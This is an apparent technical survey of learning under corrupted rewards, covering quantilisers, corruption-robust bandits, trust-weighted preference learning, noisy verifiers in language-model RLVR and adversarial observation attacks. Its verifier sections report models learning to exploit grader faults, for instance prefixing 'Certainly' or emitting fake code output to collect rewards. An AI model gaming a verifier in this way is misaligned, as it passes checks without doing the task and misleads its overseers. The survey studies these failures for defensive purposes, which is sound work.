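When no second source is available, the agent can plan for the worst case. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) takes all the reward functions that fit the feedback and maximises performance under the worst of them. In the ten-room example, this doesn't help the robot choose a single room, since any of them could be worth only 0.1, but the robot can do better by choosing at random.

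A quantilising agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there. With δ = 0.55, the robot picks from the five rooms with observed rewards of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. Even if the true reward is 0 in the last two, its expected true reward per step is (0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8) / 5 = 0.42.

Everitt and colleagues prove a general guarantee for environments where good states are plentiful. They assume that, for every δ, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states have a reward of δ or more. Let a be the largest fraction of states that may be corrupt. The chance of picking a corrupt state is then at most a / (1 − δ), so the expected true reward is at least

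δ × [1 − a / (1 − δ)]

This is largest when δ = 1 − √a, which limits the average regret to 1 − (1 − √a)². The limit is about 0.06 if 0.1% of states are corrupt, and 0.69 if 20% are, as in the ten-room example.

Randomness helps because corrupt states often have the highest readings, which is where a maximising agent goes. In the boat race, circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so a slightly lower threshold would admit many winning routes. Ordinary random exploration doesn't have the same effect. If 99 of 100 actions lead to the corrupt state, a random action will almost always lead there. A quantilising agent instead chooses randomly among destinations whose readings are above the threshold.

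Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles had a true reward of 0.1. They ran each agent 100 times for a million steps. The table gives the average true reward per step. The last column gives the average an agent should get by picking evenly among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile.

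| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Q-learning with softmax exploration | Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | Even choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 | 0.72 |

Q-learning averaged an observed reward of about 0.92 but spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilising agent did much better with two or four goals.

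With one goal, only the goal and the corrupt tile pass any of the three thresholds, so all three should give about 0.45. But at δ = 0.8, the agent was almost always on the corrupt tile, perhaps because many runs settled there before they had found the goal.

The averages also don't show how much the runs differed. In each run, the agent settles on one tile, so it ends up with either about 0.9 or nothing. Even with four goals, a single deployed robot has roughly a one-in-five chance of failing completely.

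Most agents can't collect high rewards by staying in one place, so Everitt and colleagues also define a version that chooses among policies. It requires the policies to draw their rewards from separate sets of states. Otherwise, the agent would be likely to choose the shower because many routes lead there. This version has to estimate the value of every stationary policy, which makes it impractical.

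### Corruption budgets

Another approach assumes a limit on the total amount of feedback that an adversary can alter. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) introduced this model for bandits, problems where a learner repeatedly chooses among the same few actions. One of its examples is click fraud, in which a bot keeps triggering an advert without clicking on it, so that the advert looks unpopular and a competitor's takes its place. The corruption in each round is the largest change to any action's reward, and the budget C is the sum over all rounds.

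Even a small amount of corruption can make a standard learner fail, because the learner makes its main decisions early. One common algorithm tries the actions in turn and permanently drops any that perform clearly worse than the others. An adversary can make it drop the best action by corrupting early rounds. The number of rounds the adversary must corrupt grows only with the logarithm of the total number of rounds.

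Lykouris and colleagues run several copies of the learner at different speeds. If the total corruption is C, a slow copy that acts in only one round out of every C receives about one unit of it. That is too little to mislead the slow copy, so it can override the faster ones. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) improved the guarantee so that corruption adds to the regret bound instead of multiplying it.

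Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, extended the model to problems with many states, where the adversary can change both rewards and transitions. Their regret bound includes terms that grow with C√T and C², where T is the number of episodes. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, proved a better bound:

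regret = Õ(min{1/Δ, √T} + C)

Δ is the difference in expected reward between the best policy and the second best. The Õ notation omits logarithmic factors and, here, factors that depend on the size of the problem. An episode's total reward is between 0 and 1, so regret cannot exceed T. Each episode adds to C according to the largest change the adversary made for any state and action.

The learner doesn't need to be given C. It runs several copies of a robust algorithm, each assuming a different value of C. If a copy assuming a low value earns clearly less reward than one assuming a higher value, the low value must be wrong, and the learner discards it.

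With a million episodes, √T is 1,000. If C is also 1,000, the bound is about 2,000, or 0.002 per episode. The older C² term would be a million, the most the learner could lose, so that bound would guarantee nothing.

The newer bound has the same problem when C grows in proportion to T. If the adversary adds 0.1 to C in every episode, the bound allows an average loss of about 0.1 per episode however long training lasts, so it no longer guarantees that the learner will approach the best policy. The omitted factors make this worse because they multiply C by at least the number of states times the number of actions. With ten states and four actions, the bound reaches T when C is 2.5% of T, and it then no longer rules out total failure.

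A better algorithm can't remove that factor. *On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruptions and applications to block MDP* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) proves a lower bound that also multiplies C by the numbers of states and actions, and that holds even when the learner knows C. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* proves a related limit for an adversary that corrupts a fixed fraction ε of the rewards. It constructs two MDPs that produce indistinguishable readings but whose optimal values differ by an amount proportional to √ε / (1 − γ), so more data can't reduce the resulting error.

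Corruption budgets are therefore of little use in the shower example. The fault occurs in every episode and adds the same amount to C each time, so C grows in proportion to T. The bounds suit occasional attacks, such as a burst of false clicks.

Corruption can do more damage when the adversary sees the learner's action before altering the reward. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) studies this "strong" adversary. Many bandit algorithms divide each reward by the probability of the chosen action, to compensate for choosing some actions rarely. If an action has a 1% probability, one unit of corruption then counts as 100, and a strong adversary can save its corruption budget C for rounds when such actions are chosen. Di and Gu limit how strongly any one reward can affect the estimates. For K actions, with rewards that are a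 linear function of d features, their algorithm's regret over T rounds is Õ(√(dT log K) + dC). The dC term matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors, but the learner has to know C in advance.

### Comparing several sources of feedback

If designers know who supplied each piece of feedback, they can estimate how reliable each source is. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, do this for preference-based learning, where experts look at two examples of an agent's behaviour and choose the better one. Their method, TriTrust-PBRL (TTP), learns a reward R for behaviour and a trust value α for each expert. It models the probability that expert k prefers example i to example j as

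σ(α_k × (R_i − R_j))

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. If an expert usually agrees with the learned reward, α becomes positive. If the answers look random, it moves towards zero and the expert has little influence. If the expert is consistently wrong, α becomes negative and TTP reads the answers in reverse. A reliable liar is therefore useful, provided that the learner knows who is lying.

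The mirror-image problem also arises here. Reversing the sign of R and of every α leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so three honest experts and one liar explain the data exactly as well as one honest expert and three liars. TTP assumes that honest experts outnumber liars. It starts with equal trust in every expert and a reward model that rates all behaviour the same, so the majority determines the direction of the first updates.

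Hosseini and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 200 random seeds. With three reliable experts and one adversarial one, TTP found the correct direction every time. With a large random starting reward, it did so in only 36% of runs. With one reliable expert and three adversarial ones, it failed every time.

They also trained simulated robots on feedback from four experts, one of them adversarial. On a robot-arm task called Sweep-Into, TTP reached a success rate of about 85%, compared with 100% for an agent that received the true reward. PEBBLE, which gives all experts equal weight, stayed near zero. RIME, which tries to filter out unreliable answers, reached about half of TTP's rate. On a walking task with five experts and only 500 comparisons, replacing one of three random experts with an adversarial one raised the average return from 263 to 533.

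These simulated adversaries are easy to exploit because they are consistent. When an expert in the synthetic tests reversed only some answers, TTP assigned that expert a trust value near zero or slightly positive, so it had little or nothing to gain from reading those answers in reverse. TTP also assumes that all experts share a goal. Hosseini and colleagues warn that it could treat a legitimate minority view as an attack and reverse it.

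TTP also cannot detect a mistake that most of the experts share. If most of them preferred the circling boat, it would learn to treat those who preferred winning the race as unreliable. Hosseini and colleagues suggest using outside evidence to settle which direction is right. Designers could provide this evidence by checking the answers to a few comparisons themselves, much as a safe state gives the house robot one reliable reading.

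## Noisy graders in language-model training

A verifier's mistakes, like those of the household robot's reward sensor, can be random or systematic. Results from 2025 and 2026 differ on how much these mistakes harm training. In some studies, models learned almost as well with a fifth of the verdicts reversed, while in others, wrong answer keys removed much of the benefit of training. Most of the difference comes from the kind of mistake tested in each study.

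Researchers call this training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For a mathematics problem, the verifier is usually a program that compares the model's final answer with an answer key. For code, it runs the model's program on a set of tests. Where neither is possible, a second language model acts as a judge. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. Programs that match answers mostly err by rejecting right answers in an unexpected form, such as "0.5" for "1/2", while language-model judges mostly err by accepting wrong answers. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of about 0.90. A language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.50.

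In GRPO, a false acceptance in a group with no right answers trains the model toward a wrong answer. A false rejection of the only right answer in a group makes all the rewards 0, so the model learns nothing from that question.

### The share of wrong answers

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyzed the cumulative effect of such mistakes over many updates. They consider one prompt at a time and track w, the probability that the model answers it wrongly. The verifier rejects correct answers at rate e₊ and accepts wrong ones at rate e₋, so J is 1 − e₊ − e₋, as for the robot's sensor.

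1. A right answer's average reward is 1 − e₊ and a wrong answer's is e₋. The difference is J.
2. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation σ, so the average advantage of a right answer is J/σ higher than that of a wrong one.
3. An update with learning rate η lowers the log-odds of a wrong answer by η × w(1 − w) × J/σ. The factor w(1 − w) is largest when right and wrong answers are equally common, and it is zero when all the answers are of one kind and there is nothing to compare.
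4. Converting the change in log-odds into a change in probability multiplies it by w(1 − w) again.

The share of wrong answers therefore changes at the rate

dw/dt = −η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)²

where t is training time. σ is √(q(1 − q)), and q is the share of all answers that the verifier accepts.

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether w rises or falls. If J is positive, w falls towards 0 and the model learns. If J is zero, w drifts at random. If J is negative, w rises towards 1 and the model gets worse. Among verifiers with a positive J, a noisier one slows learning but leads to the same end point, an effect Rad and colleagues call "rate, not fate".

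Their rule of thumb, that halving J doubles the number of steps, holds in the middle of training but underestimates the steps needed near the end. Take a verifier with the error rates of the robot's sensor, e₊ = 0.2 and e₋ = 0.3, so that J is 0.5. By the equation, the model learns half as fast as with a perfect verifier when half its answers are wrong, about a third as fast when 10% are wrong, and about an eighth as fast when 1% are wrong. With a perfect verifier, the rewards become nearly identical as the model improves, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation magnifies the few differences that remain. False rejections keep the standard deviation large, so the last mistakes disappear slowly, and a model with a fixed training budget may never eliminate them.

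Rad and colleagues tested the equation by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems, with eight answers per problem. They treated the unit-test results as correct and reversed them at random, independently for each answer. The table shows the share of validation problems that the model solved on its first attempt after 1,410 updates, averaged over five runs. Before training, it solved 12.8%.

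| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Training with J only slightly below zero destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. The evidence that noise slows learning without changing the final result ("rate, not fate") is weaker, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped and the experiment can't show whether they would have caught up.

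The two rows with a J of 0.3 suggest that false acceptances are worse than false rejections. Rad and colleagues connect this to the speed of learning late in training, but by their equation, late learning is faster when there are no false rejections. The start of training explains the result better. When 87% of answers are wrong, false acceptances make the rewards vary much more than false rejections do, and GRPO divides by that variation. By the equation, learning is then about 2.3 times as fast with false rejections alone as with false acceptances alone. The difference is smaller in groups of only eight answers, but learning is still faster with false rejections alone.

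### What the equation assumes

The equation assumes that the chance of a grading error depends only on whether the answer is correct. It treats each prompt separately, ignoring any effect that training on one has on another. It also describes average behaviour under small updates, using answers sampled from the current model, which is why it does not include PPO-style clipping.

The model must also sometimes produce a right answer. If it never does, w is 1 and the factor (1 − w)² is zero, so w stays at 1 however good the verifier is. False acceptances can still move probability from one wrong answer to another, but they can't create a right one. The same limit applies to methods of solution. The equation predicts that when J is positive and several methods are correct, the model gradually abandons all but the one it favoured at the start.

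Many training runs include a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which undermines "rate, not fate". Rad and colleagues show that w then settles where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance. A lower J weakens the reward's effect, so noise changes the final accuracy as well as the speed. Gupta and Joshi think this helps explain why independent reward flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, which used such a penalty and a fixed amount of training.

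Models also differ in ways J doesn't capture. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of questions reversed, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, even though J was still 0.4.

### Flipping a whole group

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, asked whether it matters how the errors are grouped. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, with sixteen answers per problem and three unit tests per answer. The reward was the share of tests passed, or −0.25 if the answer contained no code block. They used four forms of noise, which reversed single test results, all the results for one answer, one test's results for all sixteen answers, or every result for all sixteen answers.

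Reversing the whole group is the simplest case to analyse. Each reward r becomes 1 − r, so the group's mean m becomes 1 − m. An answer that was above the mean is now below it by the same amount, and the standard deviation hasn't changed, so every advantage A becomes −A. If this happens with probability p, the expected advantage is

(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p)A

For a group with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the right answer's advantage is +1.73. With p = 0.2, it is +1.73 four times out of five and −1.73 otherwise, so its average is 1.04, or 1 − 2p times the original. The same factor applies in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with random sign flips, and it equals J when both error rates are p. It is exact only for a single update within PPO's clipping range, and only if no answer in the group receives the format penalty, which the noise did not affect.

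Most runs used whole-group noise. The table gives the average of two late evaluations on 90 validation problems, with three to six training runs per noise rate.

| Groups reversed | Average score | Difference from clean training, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | – | – |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
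| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 0.355 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

Losses stayed within about 1 point up to 20% noise and were about 2 points at 30%, but the interval at 20% allows a loss of nearly 3 points. The intervals also leave out the uncertainty from using only 90 problems. The title overstates the evidence, and Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't establish a general tolerance threshold.

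The sharp drop at 40% may occur because many more problems are then reversed on most of their appearances. Each training problem came up about 33 times. If the noise reverses 30% of groups, fewer than 1% of problems should be reversed more often than not. At 40%, the figure is about one in eight. This calculation is rough, since early appearances probably matter more than late ones.

Noise seemed to do more harm when it reversed the rewards of single answers than when it reversed those of whole groups. At a noise rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864 with single-answer noise, based on only two runs, and 0.891 with group noise. One likely reason is that reversing a group whose answers all failed gives them all the same reward, so their advantages stay at zero. If the noise reverses each answer separately, a group of sixteen failures has an 81% chance of containing at least one false success,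 which then receives a large positive advantage. These errors cancel out on average, but they make each update noisier.

Experiments that apply noise to a whole group of answers at once can't show whether false acceptances are worse than false rejections. Plesner and colleagues tested 25 combinations of the two error rates this way. For each group, they randomly decided whether to reverse all the failures and, separately, whether to reverse all the successes. If only one reversal happens, every answer gets the same reward and the group provides no training signal. If both happen, every advantage changes sign. Swapping the two error rates therefore makes practically no difference to the advantages.

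Results with real graders were more mixed. When a 30-billion-parameter language model predicted the test results, Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 0.871, versus 0.900 with clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter grader, its score peaked early at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the rewards from the grader kept rising. Both graders accepted more than 90% of right answers, but the smaller one accepted more wrong answers than the larger one. Each result comes from a single run.

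### Wrong answer keys

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) made the most surprising claims of robustness. Shao's team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with answer keys that were supposed to be entirely wrong, and its MATH-500 accuracy was still within 5 points of what it reached with correct keys. Rewards assigned at random, regardless of the answer, improved accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards.

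Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that many supposedly incorrect answer keys were correct. The keys were answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a checker had marked wrong. Some were marked wrong because the reference listed only one of several valid answers, and others because the checker failed to recognise an equivalent expression. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro to list all the valid answers to each problem, compared them with the keys using a program and a language-model judge, and inspected samples by hand. They removed 16.4% of the data, which left 12,769 problems with incorrect keys.

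Training on these wrong answer keys gave accuracies 8.5 to 10 points lower than training on correct ones, across three groups of competition problems. Rewarding the model only for putting its answer in a box gave about the same accuracy as training on the wrong keys. The accuracy loss grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. Given several attempts at each problem, the model trained on wrong keys solved fewer problems than it had before training.

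The incorrect answer keys were the model's own mistakes. Because the model already tended to give those answers, it received more than twice the average reward it did with correct keys. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop, in which training strengthens the mistakes the model already tended to make.

The researchers also studied human errors in a dataset of questions that a model has to turn into database queries. They found and corrected 372 faulty examples in a random sample of 600. Five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when they trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones. This is probably the more useful result for practitioners, because nobody introduced these errors deliberately.

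Zhu and Kang go too far in describing the earlier findings as invalid. Some of the supposedly wrong keys were right, which can explain part of the gain from training on them, but not the gain from random rewards, which didn't depend on any key. Zhu and Kang also trained a model on random keys, and its accuracy fell below the starting model's, but this doesn't test random rewards. A random key is a fixed number that the model will almost never give, so right answers nearly always earn 0. Under random rewards, a right answer earns a reward as often as a wrong one does.

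Random rewards did raise scores, but only for some models and benchmarks. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and that the gain mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition. The equation of Rad and colleagues predicts no average change, because J is zero. Shao's team suggested that clipping, which the equation leaves out, strengthens behaviors the model already has, such as reasoning in code. Another explanation is that the model's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A third group argues that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gain and that strong models of other families improve too. The cause is still unsettled, but a gain on an old benchmark is poor evidence that a reward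 is good.

### Why both findings can hold

Gupta and Joshi argue that the optimistic study concerns random flips, while the pessimistic study concerns wrong labels that follow the model's own errors. This difference could produce both results, for reasons inferred below from the J equation. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

Plesner and colleagues redrew the noise every time a problem came up, so a problem that gave false rewards once usually gave correct ones the next time. A wrong answer key, however, misleads the model every time. Suppose that for each of ten prompts, the model gives the correct answer half the time and the same wrong answer the other half. In one case, redrawn noise reverses the rewards in 20% of the groups of answers, regardless of prompt. In the other, two of the ten answer keys list the model's usual wrong answer, and the other eight are correct.

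| | J with redrawn noise | J with two wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| Eight prompts | 0.6 | 1 |
| Two prompts | 0.6 | −1 |
| Average over all ten | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Two verifiers that are each wrong 20% of the time can have the same average J (the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate) but train a model differently. If the errors are redrawn each time an answer is graded, J is positive on all ten prompts, and with enough training the model gets them all right. If the errors come from wrong answer keys on two of the prompts, the model learns the other eight faster than it would under redrawn noise, but it learns to get those two wrong every time, and more training entrenches the mistakes.

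The wrong key matters less if the model never gives the answer it lists. All the model's answers to the prompt then earn 0, so J is zero there and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) similarly calls wrong labels "active" if the model's own answers can match them and "inactive" if they can't. In an intermediate case, the model might be right half the time, with a fifth of its wrong answers matching the key. J starts at −0.2 on that prompt but falls towards −1 as the model repeats the rewarded mistake and more of its wrong answers match the key.

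The two studies' results conflict less than their titles suggest. At 10% noise, Zhu and Kang found a loss of 1.5 points, which is within the confidence interval of Plesner and colleagues. At 50%, redrawn noise lowered scores by 53.5 points on the code problems, while models trained with 50% wrong keys ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below clean training on mathematics. The tasks and scores differ, but the larger loss from redrawn noise is consistent with its leaving no useful signal on any prompt at 50%, whereas wrong keys leave half the prompts intact.

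When every key is wrong, though, J is zero or negative on every prompt, so the equation predicts that the model will unlearn whatever it knew about them. Yet Zhu and Kang's model still did slightly better on new problems than the one it started from. By contrast, in the experiment of Rad and colleagues, a J of −0.1 was enough to ruin the model. The likely reason for the difference is that models generalise from one prompt to others, which the equation doesn't account for. Individual wrong keys have little in common for a model to generalise apart from the answer format, whereas a verifier that favours wrong answers on every prompt gives it a consistent pattern to learn.

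Models also vary in how easily they learn wrong answers from incorrect answer keys. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct keys with the model's most frequent wrong answer. RLVR was fairly robust overall, but Llama learned the wrong answers on MATH nearly as fast as the right ones.

### Mistakes the model can learn to trigger

A verifier can also make the same mistake on every prompt, for example by accepting any answer that contains a certain word. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built such faults into a verifier for arithmetic problems. Their two models improved from about 20% to 90% correct when trained with a perfect verifier.

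False rejections mostly delayed learning. Even when the verifier rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved normally. False acceptances were more dangerous. When the verifier accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word and stopped improving at a mediocre level, because nearly every answer earned the reward. When the word was "python", the model began to write code-like text with made-up outputs, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

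Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how well answers containing the word did at the start of training. Rewarding the word did limited harm if those answers were already better than average, but training collapsed if they were common and worse than average.

The verifier's error rate before training predicted these results poorly. In another test, the verifier accepted numbers close enough to the right answer, whether above or below it. When Egashira and colleagues made it accept errors on one side only, the initial error rate fell but the models ended up worse, probably because the rewards now pushed them to guess consistently too high or too low. Measuring J only once has the same weakness. Like the boat-racing agent that found the lagoon, a model can find the verifier's fault during training, so J can start well above zero and then fall.

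### Correcting the verifier's mistakes

GRPO's normalisation cancels the surrogate reward's correction. With e₊ = 0.2 and e₋ = 0.3, the surrogate changes rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 to 1.4, 1.4, −0.6 and −0.6. After normalisation, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as without the correction.

Corrections for GRPO therefore have to come after that step. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two. The backward correction needs both error rates and, like the surrogate reward, becomes erratic as J approaches zero. The forward correction needs only the rate of false rejections, which a designer can estimate during training by having a small language model recheck about 10% of the rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the verifier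 rejected right answers in certain formats. With real verifiers, the gains over an uncorrected rule-based reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points. Egashira and colleagues are more critical, and describe the correction as effectively a change in learning rate.

Neither correction suits wrong answer keys. With 50% of the keys wrong, Zhu and Kang found that the forward correction did no better than plain GRPO, even though they gave it the true noise rate. Four other GRPO variants that might have resisted noise did not consistently help either. On the database queries, models trained with the forward correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on corrected examples. The ten-prompt example shows a possible reason. The training signal from the two prompts with wrong keys needs its sign reversed, but a correction based on an overall error rate treats all ten prompts alike, so it strengthens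 the wrong signals along with the right ones.

*VIMPO* (Kang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does not require error rates. It uses the rewards to fit a value estimate built into the policy, then computes advantages from that estimate, so a single false reward has a less direct effect. With 25% of rewards flipped independently, VIMPO averaged 35.9 on four mathematics benchmarks and GRPO averaged 32.2. Without noise, they averaged 39.5 and 37.4, but those runs lasted longer, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of noise. Each result comes from one run, and because the flips were random, the test does not show how the method handles wrong answer keys.

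Newer work has shifted towards finding the errors themselves. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) points out that corrections need error rates, but the outcome of training also depends on the pattern of errors. Its audit gives a mathematics verifier the same correct answer written in different ways, so any rejection is a mistake and nobody has to judge the answer. Gupta and Joshi's survey (October 2026) found no method shown to work against random errors, systematic errors and errors that a model can exploit. The only remedy that worked for wrong answer keys was to recheck them.

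Egashira and colleagues tried replacing a verifier that had an exploitable fault with a perfect one on some training steps. Doing so on one step in ten was enough to rescue the runs that had stopped improving. Preventing collapse required it on every second step, which would be expensive if the perfect verifier were a human expert. Even then, most models kept using the trigger that exploited the fault. They learned to combine it with correct answers, so the faulty verifier accepted everything and all the useful learning came from the perfect one.

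## Training policies to withstand perturbed observations

Very small errors in observations can ruin a trained policy. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a deep Q-network (DQN), the neural-network version of Q-learning, to win every point in the Atari game Pong. When an attacker could change the brightness of each pixel by one step out of 255, the DQN lost every point. They also introduced the state-adversarial MDP, a model of the problem that later researchers have built on, and derived a training method from it.

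### The state-adversarial MDP

A state-adversarial MDP is an ordinary MDP with an adversary that alters the agent's observations. In each true state s, the adversary picks a false observation ŝ from a perturbation set B(s). The agent acts on ŝ, but the environment uses the true state s to produce the reward and next state. For example, if an attacker shifts a car's GPS reading, the car steers as though it were somewhere else, but whether it hits a wall depends on where it actually is. In most experiments, B(s) is a small box around s, in which each number in the observation can change by at most ε.

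In a state-adversarial MDP, the adversary knows the agent's policy and picks the observations that harm that policy most. Zhang, Chen and colleagues assume that this choice depends only on the current true state and doesn't change over time. In a robust MDP, the adversary instead changes the environment's transitions, and the agent sees the true state. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), observations are imperfect, but each state produces them with fixed probabilities, whatever the agent's policy.

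For a fixed policy, finding the worst attack is a standard problem. From the adversary's side, the agent is just part of the environment. The adversary's action is the false observation it picks, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. That makes the adversary's task an ordinary MDP, so a best attack exists and doesn't need to be random. Repeating the following update in every state gives the policy's value under that attack:

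V(s) ← min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

Here π(a|ŝ) is the probability that the agent takes action a when it observes ŝ, while the transition probability p and the reward R depend on the true state s. The update is a contraction, so each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, 22 rounds reduce the error at least tenfold, whatever the initial estimates.

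### Why there may be no best policy

A three-state example from Zhang, Chen and colleagues shows that choosing a policy is harder than evaluating one. The example can be set in the household robot's flat, where "move on" takes the robot from the hall to the kitchen, from the kitchen to the bathroom, and from the bathroom back to the hall, while "stay" leaves it where it is. The robot receives a reward of 1 when it moves on from the hall or stays in the kitchen or bathroom, and 0 otherwise. Without an attack, the best policy earns 1 at every step, so its return with γ = 0.99 is 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100.

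Now suppose the adversary can report any room. When the robot is in the hall, the adversary reports the kitchen, so the robot stays and earns nothing. In the other two rooms, it reports the hall, so the robot moves on and also earns nothing. Any deterministic policy that stays after one report and moves on after another fails in the same way. The adversary cannot affect a policy that treats all reports alike. The last row of the table applies the example's rules to a biased coin.

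| Policy | Return from hall | From kitchen | From bathroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an attack | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Same policy under attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stay with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

No deterministic policy does at least as well as the fair coin from all three rooms. In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy always would. But if the robot is equally likely to start in each room, always staying averages 66.7, which is more than either coin.

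The example also has no optimal policy, meaning one that does at least as well as every other policy from every room. Always staying earns 100 from the kitchen and bathroom, so an optimal policy would have to earn 100 from those rooms too. To do that, the robot must always stay, whatever room the adversary reports. But then it also stays in the hall, where it earns 0, less than it would by flipping a coin. The result covers only policies that react to the current observation in a fixed way, so it leaves open whether an agent with memory could do better.

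### From a bound on lost value to a penalty

The coin-flipping robot loses nothing under attack because it behaves the same whatever it observes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove a more general version of this. For any policy,

largest loss of value under attack ≤ K × largest D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

The maximum on the right covers every state s and every false observation ŝ in B(s). D is the total variation distance between the agent's action probabilities for the true and the false observation. If the robot has two actions and cleans with probability 0.9 after one observation and 0.7 after the other, D is 0.2. The constant K is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest possible absolute reward.

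K is so large that the bound is rarely useful. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, K is about 19,800, yet no policy can lose more than 100. The bound therefore rules out a total loss only if D is below about 0.005. It also limits only how much value an attack can remove, so a policy can have a small bound and still perform poorly. The fair coin, for example, loses nothing to an attack but earns only half of what is possible without one.

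The bound does suggest what to train for, which is a policy whose actions change little within the perturbation set. For robot control, PPO usually draws each action from a bell curve. The network sets its mean μ(s), and its standard deviation σ is the same in every state. Total variation distance is hard to compute for such policies, so Zhang, Chen and colleagues replace it with an upper limit, √(KL/2). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. For two bell curves with the same σ, it is the squared difference between the means divided by 2σ². With a single action dimension, the smoothness penalty is

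Σ over visited states s of max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))² / 2σ²

If σ is 0.5 and the worst false observation moves the mean from 0.2 to 0.5, that state adds 0.18 to the penalty, and D is at most √0.09 = 0.3. Training adds the penalty, multiplied by a chosen weight, to PPO's usual loss. A sum over visited states is easier to train on than the theorem's maximum over all states, but a low sum doesn't rule out a large change in the action distribution at a state the agent hasn't visited.

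A DQN always takes the action with the highest value, so D is 0 if the same action has the highest value under a false observation and 1 if it doesn't. The DQN's penalty therefore compares the action values directly. Suppose the robot would choose to clean, but under the worst false observation it values waiting at 0.75 and cleaning at 0.72. The penalty is 0.03. Once the original choice leads by a set margin under every false observation, the penalty stops pushing to increase that lead in that state.

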